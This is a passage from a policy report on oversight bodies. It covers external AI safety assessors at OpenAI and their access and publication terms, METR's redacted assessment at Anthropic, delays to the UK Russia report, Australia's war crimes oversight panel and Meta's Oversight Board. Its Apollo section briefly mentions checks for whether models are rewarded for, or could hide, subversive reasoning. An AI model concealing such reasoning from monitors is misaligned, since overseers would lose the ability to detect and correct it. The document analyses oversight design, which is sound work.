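Altman's phrase covered only access. An ordinary employee can learn a lot about a company but can publish very little of it without permission, so a promise to treat assessors like employees would not have been enough. The November terms give assessors less access than an employee has, but more freedom to publish.

| Subject | A typical employee | The assessors' terms |
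|---|---|---|
| Scope | Wide, though rarely everything | A set topic for each group; Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides |
| Assessor's staff | Not applicable | OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends |
| Contact with employees | Talks freely to colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who is not pre-approved |
| Internal chat | Yes | None of the four groups has it, according to Von Arx |
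| Redaction | Company decides | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but under Apollo's terms not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Attestation | Not applicable | Apollo needs it to publish what it learned only from employees |
| Publication | Needs permission | Apollo and Transluce publish their own reports; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | Through managers | Transluce can go to executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

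The redaction clause is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts. It limits redactions to confidential material, so OpenAI has to justify them on those grounds, and it lets Apollo tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. The protection is limited, however, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion as well as incidental secrets. Readers might then see a serious finding without the evidence for it, which OpenAI could easily dismiss.

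Attestation is a company's formal confirmation of something an assessor learned informally. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo assessor over lunch that the team skipped a planned test before a model went into internal use. Before publishing this, Apollo must either establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to attest to it, according to the summary of Apollo's terms that Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

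It is reasonable to require confirmation before an assessor publishes something an engineer said. Engineers misremember things, and some like to complain, so a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every remark its staff make. The rule may also protect the engineer, because the published fact no longer rests on one identifiable conversation. But it works well only if the assessor can find confirmation without relying on the company's word. An assessor who could search the team's messages and test logs might find a skipped test in an hour and wouldn't need the company to attest to it. Without that access, the company's attestation may be the only route to publication, which makes the publication terms stricter than they appear on paper and gives the company something close to a veto.

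A more basic problem is that Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but may publish results only about released ones. Outside evaluators asked for inside access largely because a model may be dangerous before its release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in the internal-only model, it could include this in the unredacted report for the OpenAI board committee, but it could not tell the public.

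OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products confidential, but that interest weakens over time. An agreement could allow publication when the company releases or retires the model, or after a fixed period such as six months, whichever comes first. The 2025 contracts already did something similar by defining a non-public model as one still unreleased on the proposed publication date.

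OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff is easier to defend. The stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and a company has good reason to check people before giving them access to unreleased models. But a host could use the same power to reject the team's most demanding researcher. That would be harder if the company had to name one of the permitted grounds for each rejection and the assessor could publish the number of people rejected, with little effect on anyone's privacy.

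### Who may talk to the assessors

Apollo's terms restrict employees as well as assessors. NPR reported that if someone not on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list. That may work when Apollo wants an engineer to explain a dataset, but it doesn't help an employee who has noticed something wrong and doesn't want their managers to know who raised it. Von Arx added that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

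The restriction matters more because a month earlier, on October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

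Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, the three wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and denied being the source of a leak to the press. They also argued that if employees can be suddenly dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed.

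Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still pass on something the rules protect, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule that it had let people ignore for months. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what the three shared and what the rules said at the time. The letter came from people who had just lost their jobs, and OpenAI was defending a decision that had drawn a lot of criticism.

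Whoever is right, the dismissals probably made other employees more careful with outside evaluators. Even with a generous agreement, an assessor can learn little if engineers think a frank answer could get them fired. The pre-approved list partly meets Korbak and colleagues' request for well-defined internal procedures, because employees on it know that the company has authorized the conversation. The list would be more useful with written rules on what its members may say. A company could tell all its staff in writing what kinds of information they may give an assessor without asking, and promise not to discipline anyone who follows those rules.

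Employees who are not on the list need a confidential way to reach the assessor, at least to report a safety concern. OpenAI would not always know who had spoken, and a malicious employee might use the channel to pass on trade secrets. But the assessors work under confidentiality terms, and Apollo would still need attestation or independent evidence before it could publish anything it heard. Because the attestation rule makes open conversation less risky for the company, there is less reason to restrict the conversations as well.

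### Apollo's complaint

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that Apollo's access was narrower than the agreement had suggested, because OpenAI understood the entire assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the pilot did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), so it knew when it entered the agreement that its access would be limited.

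OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

The two sides disagree about whether the narrow scope is the whole assessment or only its beginning, and OpenAI's November announcement gives some support to each. It divided Apollo's work into two stages and listed the access for the first stage only, which fits Chen's word "initial". But that access covered more than one part of one model's training. OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", evaluation results, records of flagged behavior and researchers who could provide context. The word "selected" let OpenAI decide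 how many models to share. In the quoted reply, Chen does not say how much access Apollo would get at first or when it would get more.

Nightingale, the group that Von Arx founded, wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Meinke's description of the access strongly supports that conclusion. Three of Apollo's four claims concern testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversive reasoning, and records from part of one training run provide little evidence about any of them. Even on the fourth claim, Apollo could report only that it had found no reward for subversion in the part it examined. If the scope stayed that narrow, OpenAI would have neutralized the assessment on most of the questions it was meant to answer. The talks were continuing as of December 5, so it is too early to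 say that this has happened.

The dispute also affects OpenAI's case against government-led oversight. Faisal writes that the company has resisted such oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models and that companies can stay safe by hosting groups such as Apollo. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. If assessors can see very little but don't say so, their presence still supports the argument that hosting them keeps companies safe.

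A schedule attached to the agreement could have prevented much of the quarrel. For each claim the assessor is to test, it would list the models, training stages and record systems the company will open, with a date for each. OpenAI could reasonably object that the list would disclose unreleased products and that training plans change from week to week. The public version could therefore omit names and give only quantities, such as six checkpoints from each of two unreleased models. The company could still change the schedule, but the assessor could show exactly what had changed, and the two sides would not have to argue over what "selected" meant.

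### What METR could publish about Anthropic

An evaluator can get a company's information but be unable to publish most of it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It found that on well-specified tasks, they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

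A company might well prefer to keep this finding quiet. NPR reported that it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation. METR also said that month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's control over the evidence did not stop METR from reaching an unwelcome conclusion or publishing it.

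Readers can't check the estimate for mistakes because it relies on data that nobody outside Anthropic and METR has seen, so its credibility depends heavily on METR's reputation. METR did at least tell readers that the missing evidence was the most informative part. Otherwise, they might have assumed the estimate was based only on the published evidence and thought it less well supported than it was.

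Outsiders cannot easily judge Anthropic's reason for the redactions. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the danger that METR was measuring. It could also help Anthropic's competitors, so the company would have had a commercial motive to withhold it even if there were no danger. A second evaluator could read the full evidence under the same confidentiality terms and state publicly whether it supports the conclusion. A few more people would see the confidential material, but readers would no longer depend on a single group's word.

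### The companies' reasons

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason to limit what assessors can do. A training method that was expensive to develop could lose much of its value if an assessor described it in a public report, and Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the redaction of intellectual property. An assessor who later joined a competitor would also bring a good deal of knowledge with them. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address that risk without limiting what the assessor may read.

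Security is another reason to limit access, since each additional person who can use unreleased models gives a thief one more target. But Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding evaluators in the company can provide deeper access under stronger security controls than remote testing allows. OpenAI is supplying Transluce with devices and a workspace on its premises, so sensitive files need not leave the building. Security is therefore a better reason to strictly limit what assessors take out than to limit what they read inside. Congress made the same distinction when it let the nuclear safety board read drafts but barred the board from publishing them.

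Internal chat is harder to open to outside assessors. It contains medical news, legal advice and gossip as well as technical arguments, and employees may write less candidly if they know that outsiders are reading. Assessors don't need all of it, so the company could open only the channels of the teams whose work is being assessed and exclude personnel and legal matters. Employees would still be less candid, but the difference may be small in a company that already keeps searchable records of what they write.

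OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and help establish good practice. The field is new, and starting with a six-week pilot is a sensible way to find problems. But OpenAI had existing work to build on. The AI Evaluator Forum had published a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions. Charnock and colleagues had also recommended in September that assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

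The lack of a standard also doesn't explain the gap between Altman's promise and the terms, because Altman had chosen the standard. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. A kinder reading is that the pilot is a first step toward the promise. The fuller assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027 will be some evidence of which reading is right.

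### How far meta-transparency helps

Meta-transparency is an assessor's right to tell the public what it was not allowed to see or say, and how that limits its conclusions. Apollo calls OpenAI's agreement to meta-transparency an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Neither group could have promised this under the 2025 contracts without the company's consent, because those contracts made their own terms confidential.

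The right discourages a host from refusing requests. Officials at the Energy Department could leave the nuclear safety board's requests unanswered for months before the public heard of it. An AI company that expects a public report to list its refusals has a reason to grant requests it can't comfortably explain refusing. Meinke's complaint reached the public less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, while there was still time to widen the scope. Chen's irritation suggests that the company felt the pressure, though that doesn't show the pressure will work.

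Disclosure also protects readers from false reassurance. If Apollo reports that it found no subversion, readers need to know whether it looked at twenty training runs or part of one. Stating the scope helps them judge how much weight to give the finding, and makes it harder for the company to cite the report to support claims Apollo never tested.

The right to report a refusal doesn't supply the missing information. Suppose an assessor reports that OpenAI declined to attest to one point about a training run. The point might be trivial, or it might be the most serious finding of the assessment, and readers can't tell which unless the assessor is allowed to describe its subject and importance. An agreement should therefore let the assessor both record each refusal and rate its importance, for instance by stating that the missing material could have reversed a conclusion.

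Assessors can also report only the gaps they know about. Transluce can list the requests that OpenAI declined, but not the documents it didn't know to request. An employee might have come across such a document in a message or a meeting, which is where the November terms are weakest. Even a long, candid list of limitations could therefore omit the most important one. The company could reduce this risk by giving assessors an index of the relevant evaluations, incidents and message channels at the start, even if it withheld some of the contents.

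An assessor can also be tempted to use the right gently. Transluce will write its report on the pilot while the details of the larger assessment are still unsettled, and it hopes to embed evaluators in other companies too. An assessor in that position may describe a damaging refusal as a minor constraint without anyone at the host asking it to. A standard form such as AEF-1 can help, because an assessor that answers the same questions about access and redaction after every assessment does not have to decide each time whether mentioning a refusal would seem hostile.

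## Setting deadlines: delay before, during and after a review

An oversight body can have capable members and all the records it needs and still report too late to matter. If the host consults it late, the body can only comment on a settled plan, as happened when Axon announced its school drones before its board had reviewed them. If the host delays the body's work or the clearance of its report, people get the finding too late to use it. If the host delays its response, the decision may already have been made, or the officials responsible may have left, before anyone has to answer.

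The harm a delay does depends mostly on what happens during it. A six-week delay that may be harmless in a quiet year may do a great deal of harm just before an election.

### The Russia report

The Intelligence and Security Committee examines the UK's intelligence agencies on behalf of Parliament. Its members come from both houses, but the government is in effect its host. The prime minister nominates the members in consultation with the leader of the opposition. Unlike any other select committee, it also needs the government's agreement to publish its reports, Lord Ricketts told the House of Lords in November 2019. The prime minister may exclude material only if publishing it would harm the agencies' continuing work, according to an LSE blog post.

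The Intelligence and Security Committee finished its report on Russian activity in the UK in March 2019. Clearance began on March 28, Lord Butler said in a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2019). The committee, the intelligence agencies and the Cabinet Office then worked on corrections and redactions until early October. On October 17 the committee sent the report to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and said it expected to publish "imminently" (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2019).

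Dominic Grieve, chair of the Intelligence and Security Committee, told the Commons that by long-standing agreement the prime minister would try to respond within ten days (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee Report on Russia*, 2019). Kevan Jones, another member, said this meant working days, which puts the deadline at October 31 (The New World, *Intelligence committee hits back at No 10 over Russia report delay claims*). Johnson had not replied about the Russia report by November 5, the last day Parliament sat before the election. The committee could publish only by laying the report before a sitting Parliament, and its members lost their posts when Parliament dissolved.

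Johnson cleared the report on December 13, the day after the election, when there was no longer a committee to publish it (Defty, 2020, *Where is the Intelligence and Security Committee*).

| Stage | Dates | Days | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections and redactions | March 28 to October 17, 2019 | 203 | The committee, the agencies and the Cabinet Office |
| With the prime minister while Parliament sat | October 17 to November 5 | 19 | The prime minister |
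| With the prime minister during the campaign | November 5 to December 13 | 38 | The prime minister |
| Cleared but unpublished | December 13 to July 21, 2020 | 221 | The prime minister, to nominate members; then Parliament and the new committee |

The new committee published the report 278 days after the old one had sent it to Johnson. Johnson took 57 days (41 working days) to clear the text, about four times the agreed period, but most of the delay came afterwards.

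### The government's explanation

Christopher Pincher, the minister who answered Grieve in the Commons, said the law required a thorough check and that such reports took about six weeks on average. He added that Johnson had been busy negotiating Britain's withdrawal from the European Union.

Pincher's figure of "approximately six weeks" includes the roughly two weeks between the government's answer and publication in both of the 2018 precedents he cited. According to the dates he gave, the committee sent a report on detainees on May 10, asked for an answer by May 24 and got one on May 30, after 20 days. It sent two other reports on October 12, asked for an answer by October 26 and got one on November 8, after 27 days. A source close to the committee objected to the six-week figure for the same reason in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Russia report could have been published within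 an hour* (2019), saying that it "conflates" clearance with the committee's own preparations.

The precedents support the government on one point, because when Parliament rose on November 5, Johnson had held the report for 19 days, slightly less than Downing Street had taken in either 2018 case. He eventually held it for 57 days, more than twice as long as the slower 2018 case. But he had little reason to hurry after Parliament rose, since nobody could publish the report until a new committee existed.

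Ministers were also right that neither the law nor the government's memorandum of understanding with the committee set a deadline for clearance. When an MP asked why Johnson had not complied with a requirement to explain the delay, Pincher replied that "there is no requirement", according to Parallel Parliament.

The security argument is weaker, because the agencies had already agreed the redactions and, as Grieve told the Commons, had said publicly that morning that publication would not prejudice their work. He accepted that earlier answers had sometimes been late, but the committee's staff knew of no other case in which the prime minister had given no explanation.

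A prompt answer would probably have been enough to get the report out, even though the Parliament ended only five days after the October 31 deadline and the committee had needed two weeks in 2018. This time the report seems to have been ready. Baroness Altmann told the Lords that everything except publication had been arranged, and according to the Bureau's headline, the remaining work would take an hour.

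None of this establishes a motive. The Institute for Government's *The row over the Intelligence and Security Committee* observed that nobody knew why the report had not appeared, though the row gave the impression that the government was stalling for political reasons. Whatever the motive, voters could not read the conclusions the committee had reached before they voted, so the government had neutralized the committee on this subject for that election.

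### Seven months without a committee

According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*, the government said after the election that the report belonged to the independent committee and was not the government's to publish. This was correct, but the committee did not exist because Johnson had not nominated its members.

In April 2020 a Cabinet Office minister said the committee was being formed "as quickly as current circumstances allow". Defty calls this explanation barely tenable. Johnson's illness that month does not explain the delay before or after it, and by June Labour had had a new leader for two months whom the government could consult. Parliament had also appointed all its other committees by May 20. On June 16 a cross-party group of 26 MPs asked Johnson to publish the report, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The Bureau presses Number 10 to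 release the delayed Russia report* (2020). Janes reported that by late June Parliament had gone longer without the committee than at any time since its creation in 1994.

Until 2013 the prime minister chose the committee's chair, but the members now elect one themselves. In March 2020 the press reported that Johnson wanted Chris Grayling, a former transport secretary, as chair. The members elected Julian Lewis instead, even though Johnson had nominated them. The election rule let the committee choose its own leader but could not prevent delay, because the members could not vote until Johnson had nominated them. It is not known whether a wish for a friendly chair slowed those nominations.

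### Australia's war crimes panel

In November 2020 an inquiry led by Major General Paul Brereton reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. The defence minister appointed three part-time outsiders to oversee the Department of Defence's response to the inquiry's 143 recommendations. In their *Final Report to the Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence*, the three appointees, Thom, Cornall and Black (2023), credit the whole department with willing cooperation, but they still had trouble with timing at every stage.

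The panel tackled late consultation first. Its members realized that their comments would be "of very limited value" if they waited until each response was final, and in January 2021 the department's leaders agreed to consult them during drafting. But early involvement made it harder for the panel to judge the results independently. Rufus Black, the panel's ethicist, argued at length against the army's new method of teaching ethics and proposed an alternative. In January 2023 the chief of the Defence Force ordered the army to drop its method. The panel then had to assess an ethics program that one of its own members had helped to shape. A larger body could leave such assessments to members who took no part in the drafting, but that is difficult for a panel of three.

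The Afghanistan Inquiry Implementation Oversight Panel's comments on the pace of reform were mixed. In *Report Number 7*, in August 2022, it warned that the department had merged Brereton's recommendations into a wider program, and that some had lost their direct connection to the special forces and "the urgency needed". A year later, in *Report Number 11*, it described a policy on rest between deployments that had been in force since January. The policy covered only warlike operations and nobody had yet asked for a waiver, so the panel expected its term to end that November without seeing the policy tested, even though the minister, Richard Marles, had already extended the term by a year. There is no sign that the department was stalling.

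The report was published later than it needed to be. The panel delivered its final version on November 8, 2023, and the department had advised that it did not need to be classified, but the panel's terms let Marles decide whether to table it in Parliament. He authorized its release about six months later, according to The Australian's *Diggers’ fury as commanders duck responsibility for war crimes, report warns* (2024). AAP reported that a senator had obtained it through a request in the Senate. McCarthy's hostile account, *Richard Marles concealed war crimes report, denying justice for David McBride* (2024), counts three Senate orders and numerous freedom of information requests.

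Security or legal review can't easily explain those six months. In 2020, under an earlier government, redacted versions of two of the three parts of Brereton's much more sensitive report were public 13 days after its delivery. Marles's spokesperson said in May 2024 that the government was still working on the issues the panel had raised. That is a reason to delay its reply, but the government could have published the report first.

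The panel's quarterly reports were even harder to get. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Afghanistan Inquiry Reform Plan*, the first six are Cabinet papers, which stay closed for 20 to 30 years, and the other six are public only in redacted form. The panel's concerns about pace therefore put little public pressure on the department during the reforms.

Marles (2024), in *Statement on the closure of the Afghanistan Inquiry Report*, defended the government's pace, saying the government was "unapologetic in taking the necessary time" to complete each recommendation. This is a reasonable defence of the reforms. Forty-two recommendations were outstanding when the government took office in 2022, and by September 2024 only four remained, all waiting on criminal investigations. Marles also cited the panel's confidence in the reforms, but did not answer its most uncomfortable criticism,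 that nobody had looked closely at the collective responsibility of the military's most senior leaders.

That question came up again in October 2026. IGADF's *Inquiry into the Cultural Context* (2026), a summary from the military's inspector-general, found that weakened governance had let misleading reports reach higher command over an extended period. Admiral Mark Hammond, who had become defence chief that July, could not tell senators in any detail what consequences commanders had faced, according to The Queenslander's *Consequences murky for out-of-control special forces* (2026). The panel had already noted in 2023 how much the senior ranks had changed since the war, and after such a long delay any answer has to come from people who weren't in charge at the time.

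Delay probably did the most damage to the Afghan families. Brereton had recommended compensating them without waiting for criminal trials, which could take years. Australian forces had already routinely paid for civilian deaths and damaged property during operations in Afghanistan. But the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, nine months after the inquiry reported. After that, the panel wrote, the barriers to payment were apparently insurmountable. Officials would struggle to find the families, the banks were in poor condition, and a cash payment could make its recipient a target.

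A compensation regulation took effect on July 19, 2024, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Closure of the Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2024). More than two years later, over 100 Afghans had applied and Australia had paid none of them, according to Rahmati's *Australia Has Yet to Pay Afghan War Victims Compensation* (2026). It is uncertain whether Australia could have found and paid the families in those first nine months, while the war was still going on, but doing so became much harder afterwards.

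### When delay is necessary

Security checks and legal reviews take time, and a host would be right to distrust a body that refused to wait for them. The 203 days of corrections and redactions in London may have been too many, but the text being checked contained secrets, and Grieve described that stage to the Commons without complaint. In October 2021, Australia's inspector-general dropped some planned interviews from the cultural inquiry to avoid interfering with criminal investigations. That weakened the inquiry, but the reason was specific, and the published summary disclosed it.

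An outsider can ask what work remains, who is doing it and when they expect to finish. Agencies removing secrets from a report should be able to answer. In November 2019 ministers said only that senior officials were reviewing the Russia report and that Johnson would respond "in due course".

The reason for delay may also apply to only part of a document. The Australian authorities withheld the volume of Brereton's report that might have compromised prosecutions and published the other two parts with redactions. If a host says one sensitive chapter is holding up a whole report, the oversight body should ask to publish the rest.

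The most important check is whether the delay will run past an event that would make the finding much less useful, such as an election, a vote or the departure of troops. A host acting in good faith will normally try to finish sooner as that event approaches. If it can't, it should explain what harm publishing on time would cause.

Hosts can also legitimately worry that an oversight body will time a report to embarrass the government just before an election. The Russia report had entered clearance seven months earlier, so it is not a persuasive example, although one MP asked Pincher whether the committee was bullying the government into a hasty release. In other cases, a rule could prevent such timing by letting the host hold any report that arrives less than ten working days before Parliament dissolves.

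### Clocks, default publication and reappointment

Britain and Australia both used fixed deadlines, with different results. The Australian panel had to report to the minister every quarter, and it delivered all twelve reports within 16 days of the end of the period they covered. In Britain the deadline applied to the host, and only by custom. The time allowed had already grown from five days to ten in 2010, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and Downing Street exceeded it in both of the precedents Pincher cited as well as with the Russia report. The government faced no consequence for missing the deadline beyond some criticism.

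Publication by default would attach a consequence to missing the deadline. If the prime minister did not object in time, the committee could publish the version the agencies had cleared. Neither the British committee nor the Australian panel had this rule, so its effect can only be estimated. The committee could have published the Russia report on November 4, 2019, with a day to spare. A 30-day default would have released the Australian panel's final report in early December 2023, five months sooner.

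Automatic publication could let a real secret out through an official's mistake. Limiting it to text that the agencies have already approved removes most of that risk, and the prime minister could still stop a passage by signing a statement that publishing it would harm the agencies' work. A determined host might then object to everything on the last day, or slow down the earlier negotiations over redactions. Those negotiations shouldn't end in automatic publication, because the text still contains secrets. But the oversight body could be free to announce when it submitted the report and how many passages remain in dispute.

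Default publication would not have helped after November 5, when there was no committee and no sitting Parliament. Automatic reappointment is meant to fill that gap, but the British committee did not have it either. Delays in forming the committee had drawn criticism after the 2015 and 2017 elections. The 2017 delay lasted more than five months, and the next was longer despite the criticism.

The simplest rule would keep the old members in office until Parliament approved new ones. But some may have stood down, as at least two of the committee's members did in 2019, and voters may have just rejected others. A narrower rule could let parliamentary officials publish any report that the prime minister has cleared. This would give former MPs no continuing power, and the Russia report would have appeared in December 2019, about seven months earlier than it did.

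This would not have restarted the committee's inquiries into China and right-wing terrorism, which also had to wait for new members. Preventing that delay would require a deadline for the prime minister's nominations, perhaps eight weeks after an election. If the prime minister missed it, each house could choose members itself. The prime minister would lose some control over who sees secret material, but could keep the right to object to a candidate on stated security grounds.

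A temporary body like the Australian panel is supposed to end, so it may have to leave some things untested. Its terms could let the members reconvene for a few days once there is evidence on these, such as the first requests to waive the rest policy. The department would have to keep the records and pay for the visit, a small cost after three years of oversight.

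## Publishing findings and making the host answer

Even a timely finding can have no effect if only the host reads it, or if everyone reads it but the host changes nothing. The designers of an oversight body must decide who will see its findings and what the host has to do in response.

Private advice is the easiest arrangement for a host to accept, because the host can drop a bad plan without embarrassment. But the host can also ignore the advice without anyone noticing. Publication after the host's review protects real secrets and catches mistakes, provided that the host may object only on those grounds. If the oversight body can publish freely, the host can't control the text, but a host that can't check a draft for secrets has a reason to show the body less.

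A host with a duty to respond can still reject what the oversight body recommends, so the duty can cover almost anything the body examines, as it does for the formal recommendations of the US nuclear safety board. Binding decisions remove that choice, which gives hosts good reason to confine them to matters where they can accept losing.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has given its Oversight Board a mix of these powers. The board publishes its findings, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta has also promised to reply publicly to each of the board's policy recommendations within 60 days.

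### The board's charter and its money

Facebook, now Meta, faced widespread anger in 2018 over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and over hate speech that contributed to violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for a kind of supreme court to settle hard questions about what people may post. The company completed the Oversight Board's charter in September 2019, giving the board authority to overrule Zuckerberg on such questions, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019).

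The board began work in 2020. Users can appeal to it after exhausting Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can refer cases too. The board chooses which cases to hear. Meta can also ask it for a policy advisory opinion, a review of a whole area of policy.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so the company should not be able to take back money it has already paid in. This protects the board from a sudden cut during a dispute, but it doesn't oblige Meta to pay in more. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes a $30 million contribution that would fund operations through 2027. Reuters described the same year's commitment as at least $30 million annually for three years, a far larger total that is hard to reconcile with the board's figure.

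In May 2026 Meta gave the Oversight Board another $13 million. The board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced that the money would secure its operations through 2028 and that Meta had renewed its promise to respond publicly to recommendations (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). But Meta had cut the board's funding earlier in the year and reportedly planned more cuts in 2027 and 2028, according to TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), which relays reporting by the newsletter Platformer. The new money may not have changed a plan to stop funding the board after 2028.

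The board's funding is therefore assured for about two more years, so its members can criticize Meta now without risking next month's salaries. Most of the bodies in the earlier cases lacked that protection. But the members also know that Meta will decide whether the board exists in 2029.

### What a binding ruling reaches

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another person reported the video, and both appealed when it stayed up, but no human at Meta reviewed it. When the board took up the case, Meta concluded that the video broke none of its rules and did not need a label marking it as AI-made.

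On September 17, 2026, the Oversight Board overruled Meta and required it to remove an AI video faking a UK councillor's views on immigration, because it was hate speech against refugees. The board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* also records that some members disagreed because they thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection.

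By the test for neutralization, the board was clearly not neutralized in this case. It reached a conclusion its host disliked, published it, and could require the host to comply unless doing so would break the law. But the ruling came ten months after the post, and the video and its photo album had together received only a little over 5,000 views.

The board also can't hear many such cases. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. A court that decides so small a share of its appeals has to rely on other people following its precedents, and Meta has not bound itself to follow the board's. The board's wider influence depends on its recommendations, which Meta may refuse.

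### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

In its first year, the board only noted whether Meta had agreed to a recommendation. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, traces how this changed after the board created an implementation committee in July 2021 and hired staff to check what Meta had done. The board now rates each reply on whether it addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a timeline and commits to action. It then tracks the work separately and asks Meta for proof.

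The board's latest full count dates from August 18, 2025, when it had made 317 recommendations.

| Status, as judged by the board | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly carried out, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports it as done, or as work it already does, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
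| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The Oversight Board's headline figure is that 74% of its recommendations are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The first four rows come to 77%, however, and all seven account for only 315 recommendations. The board explains neither difference. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta counts 326 recommendations that it had answered by the end of 2025, and says that for 80% of them it has committed either to implement the recommendation or to explore whether it can.

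Both figures are accurate as worded but easy to misread. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported that Meta had "implemented about 75%" of the recommendations, but the board can confirm full implementation for 19% and full or partial implementation for 34%.

The gap comes partly from what each category includes. "Work Meta already does" counts toward the 74%, even though a recommendation that Meta had already satisfied did not change the company. This answer is sometimes honest, because the board can't see inside the company and may ask for something that already exists. But if Meta publishes no proof, nobody outside can tell whether the work exists.

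Meta's label "complete" is more misleading. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* defines it as full or partial implementation "in line with our response", so Meta measures its work against its own reply, which may have promised much less than the board requested. Meta also stops giving updates once it labels an item complete.

For example, the board asked Meta to make sure that the Meta Content Library, a research tool, was at least as good as CrowdTangle, the older tool it replaced. The board set the test in advance. In a survey with first results due by early 2025, at least 75% of a representative sample of users had to say they could reasonably carry on their research with the new tool. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta described user feedback and a public log of improvements but mentioned no survey, and it marked the item complete.

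In another case from the same appendix, the board had asked for figures on account restrictions broken down by region and country. Meta marked this complete, citing reports it publishes under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Those reports cover only EU member states, so they don't help readers elsewhere, and European law is at least partly responsible for them.

Meta also counts "assessing feasibility" as a positive answer in its 80% figure. On May 8, 2026, Meta replied to seven recommendations about AI-generated content and misinformation in crises. It accepted none in full. It promised to implement three in part, began assessing the feasibility of two, described one as work it already did, and rejected one, a proposal for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content. By Meta's measure, at least five of the seven replies are positive.

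The strict count is biased in the opposite direction. Shiffman and colleagues note that anyone can verify a change to a public rule by reading it, whereas a change to how moderators work may leave no public trace. Meta may have privacy reasons for withholding the data that would prove such a change, or may never have collected it. Some of the 47 unproved claims are probably true, so the 34% is best read as the share outsiders can confirm. That share has risen from 27% in December 2023.

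### The January 2025 policy change

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced the largest change to its content rules in years. It dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property", and stopped scanning proactively for violations it considered less severe. It also began replacing outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no examples of overreach and no error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

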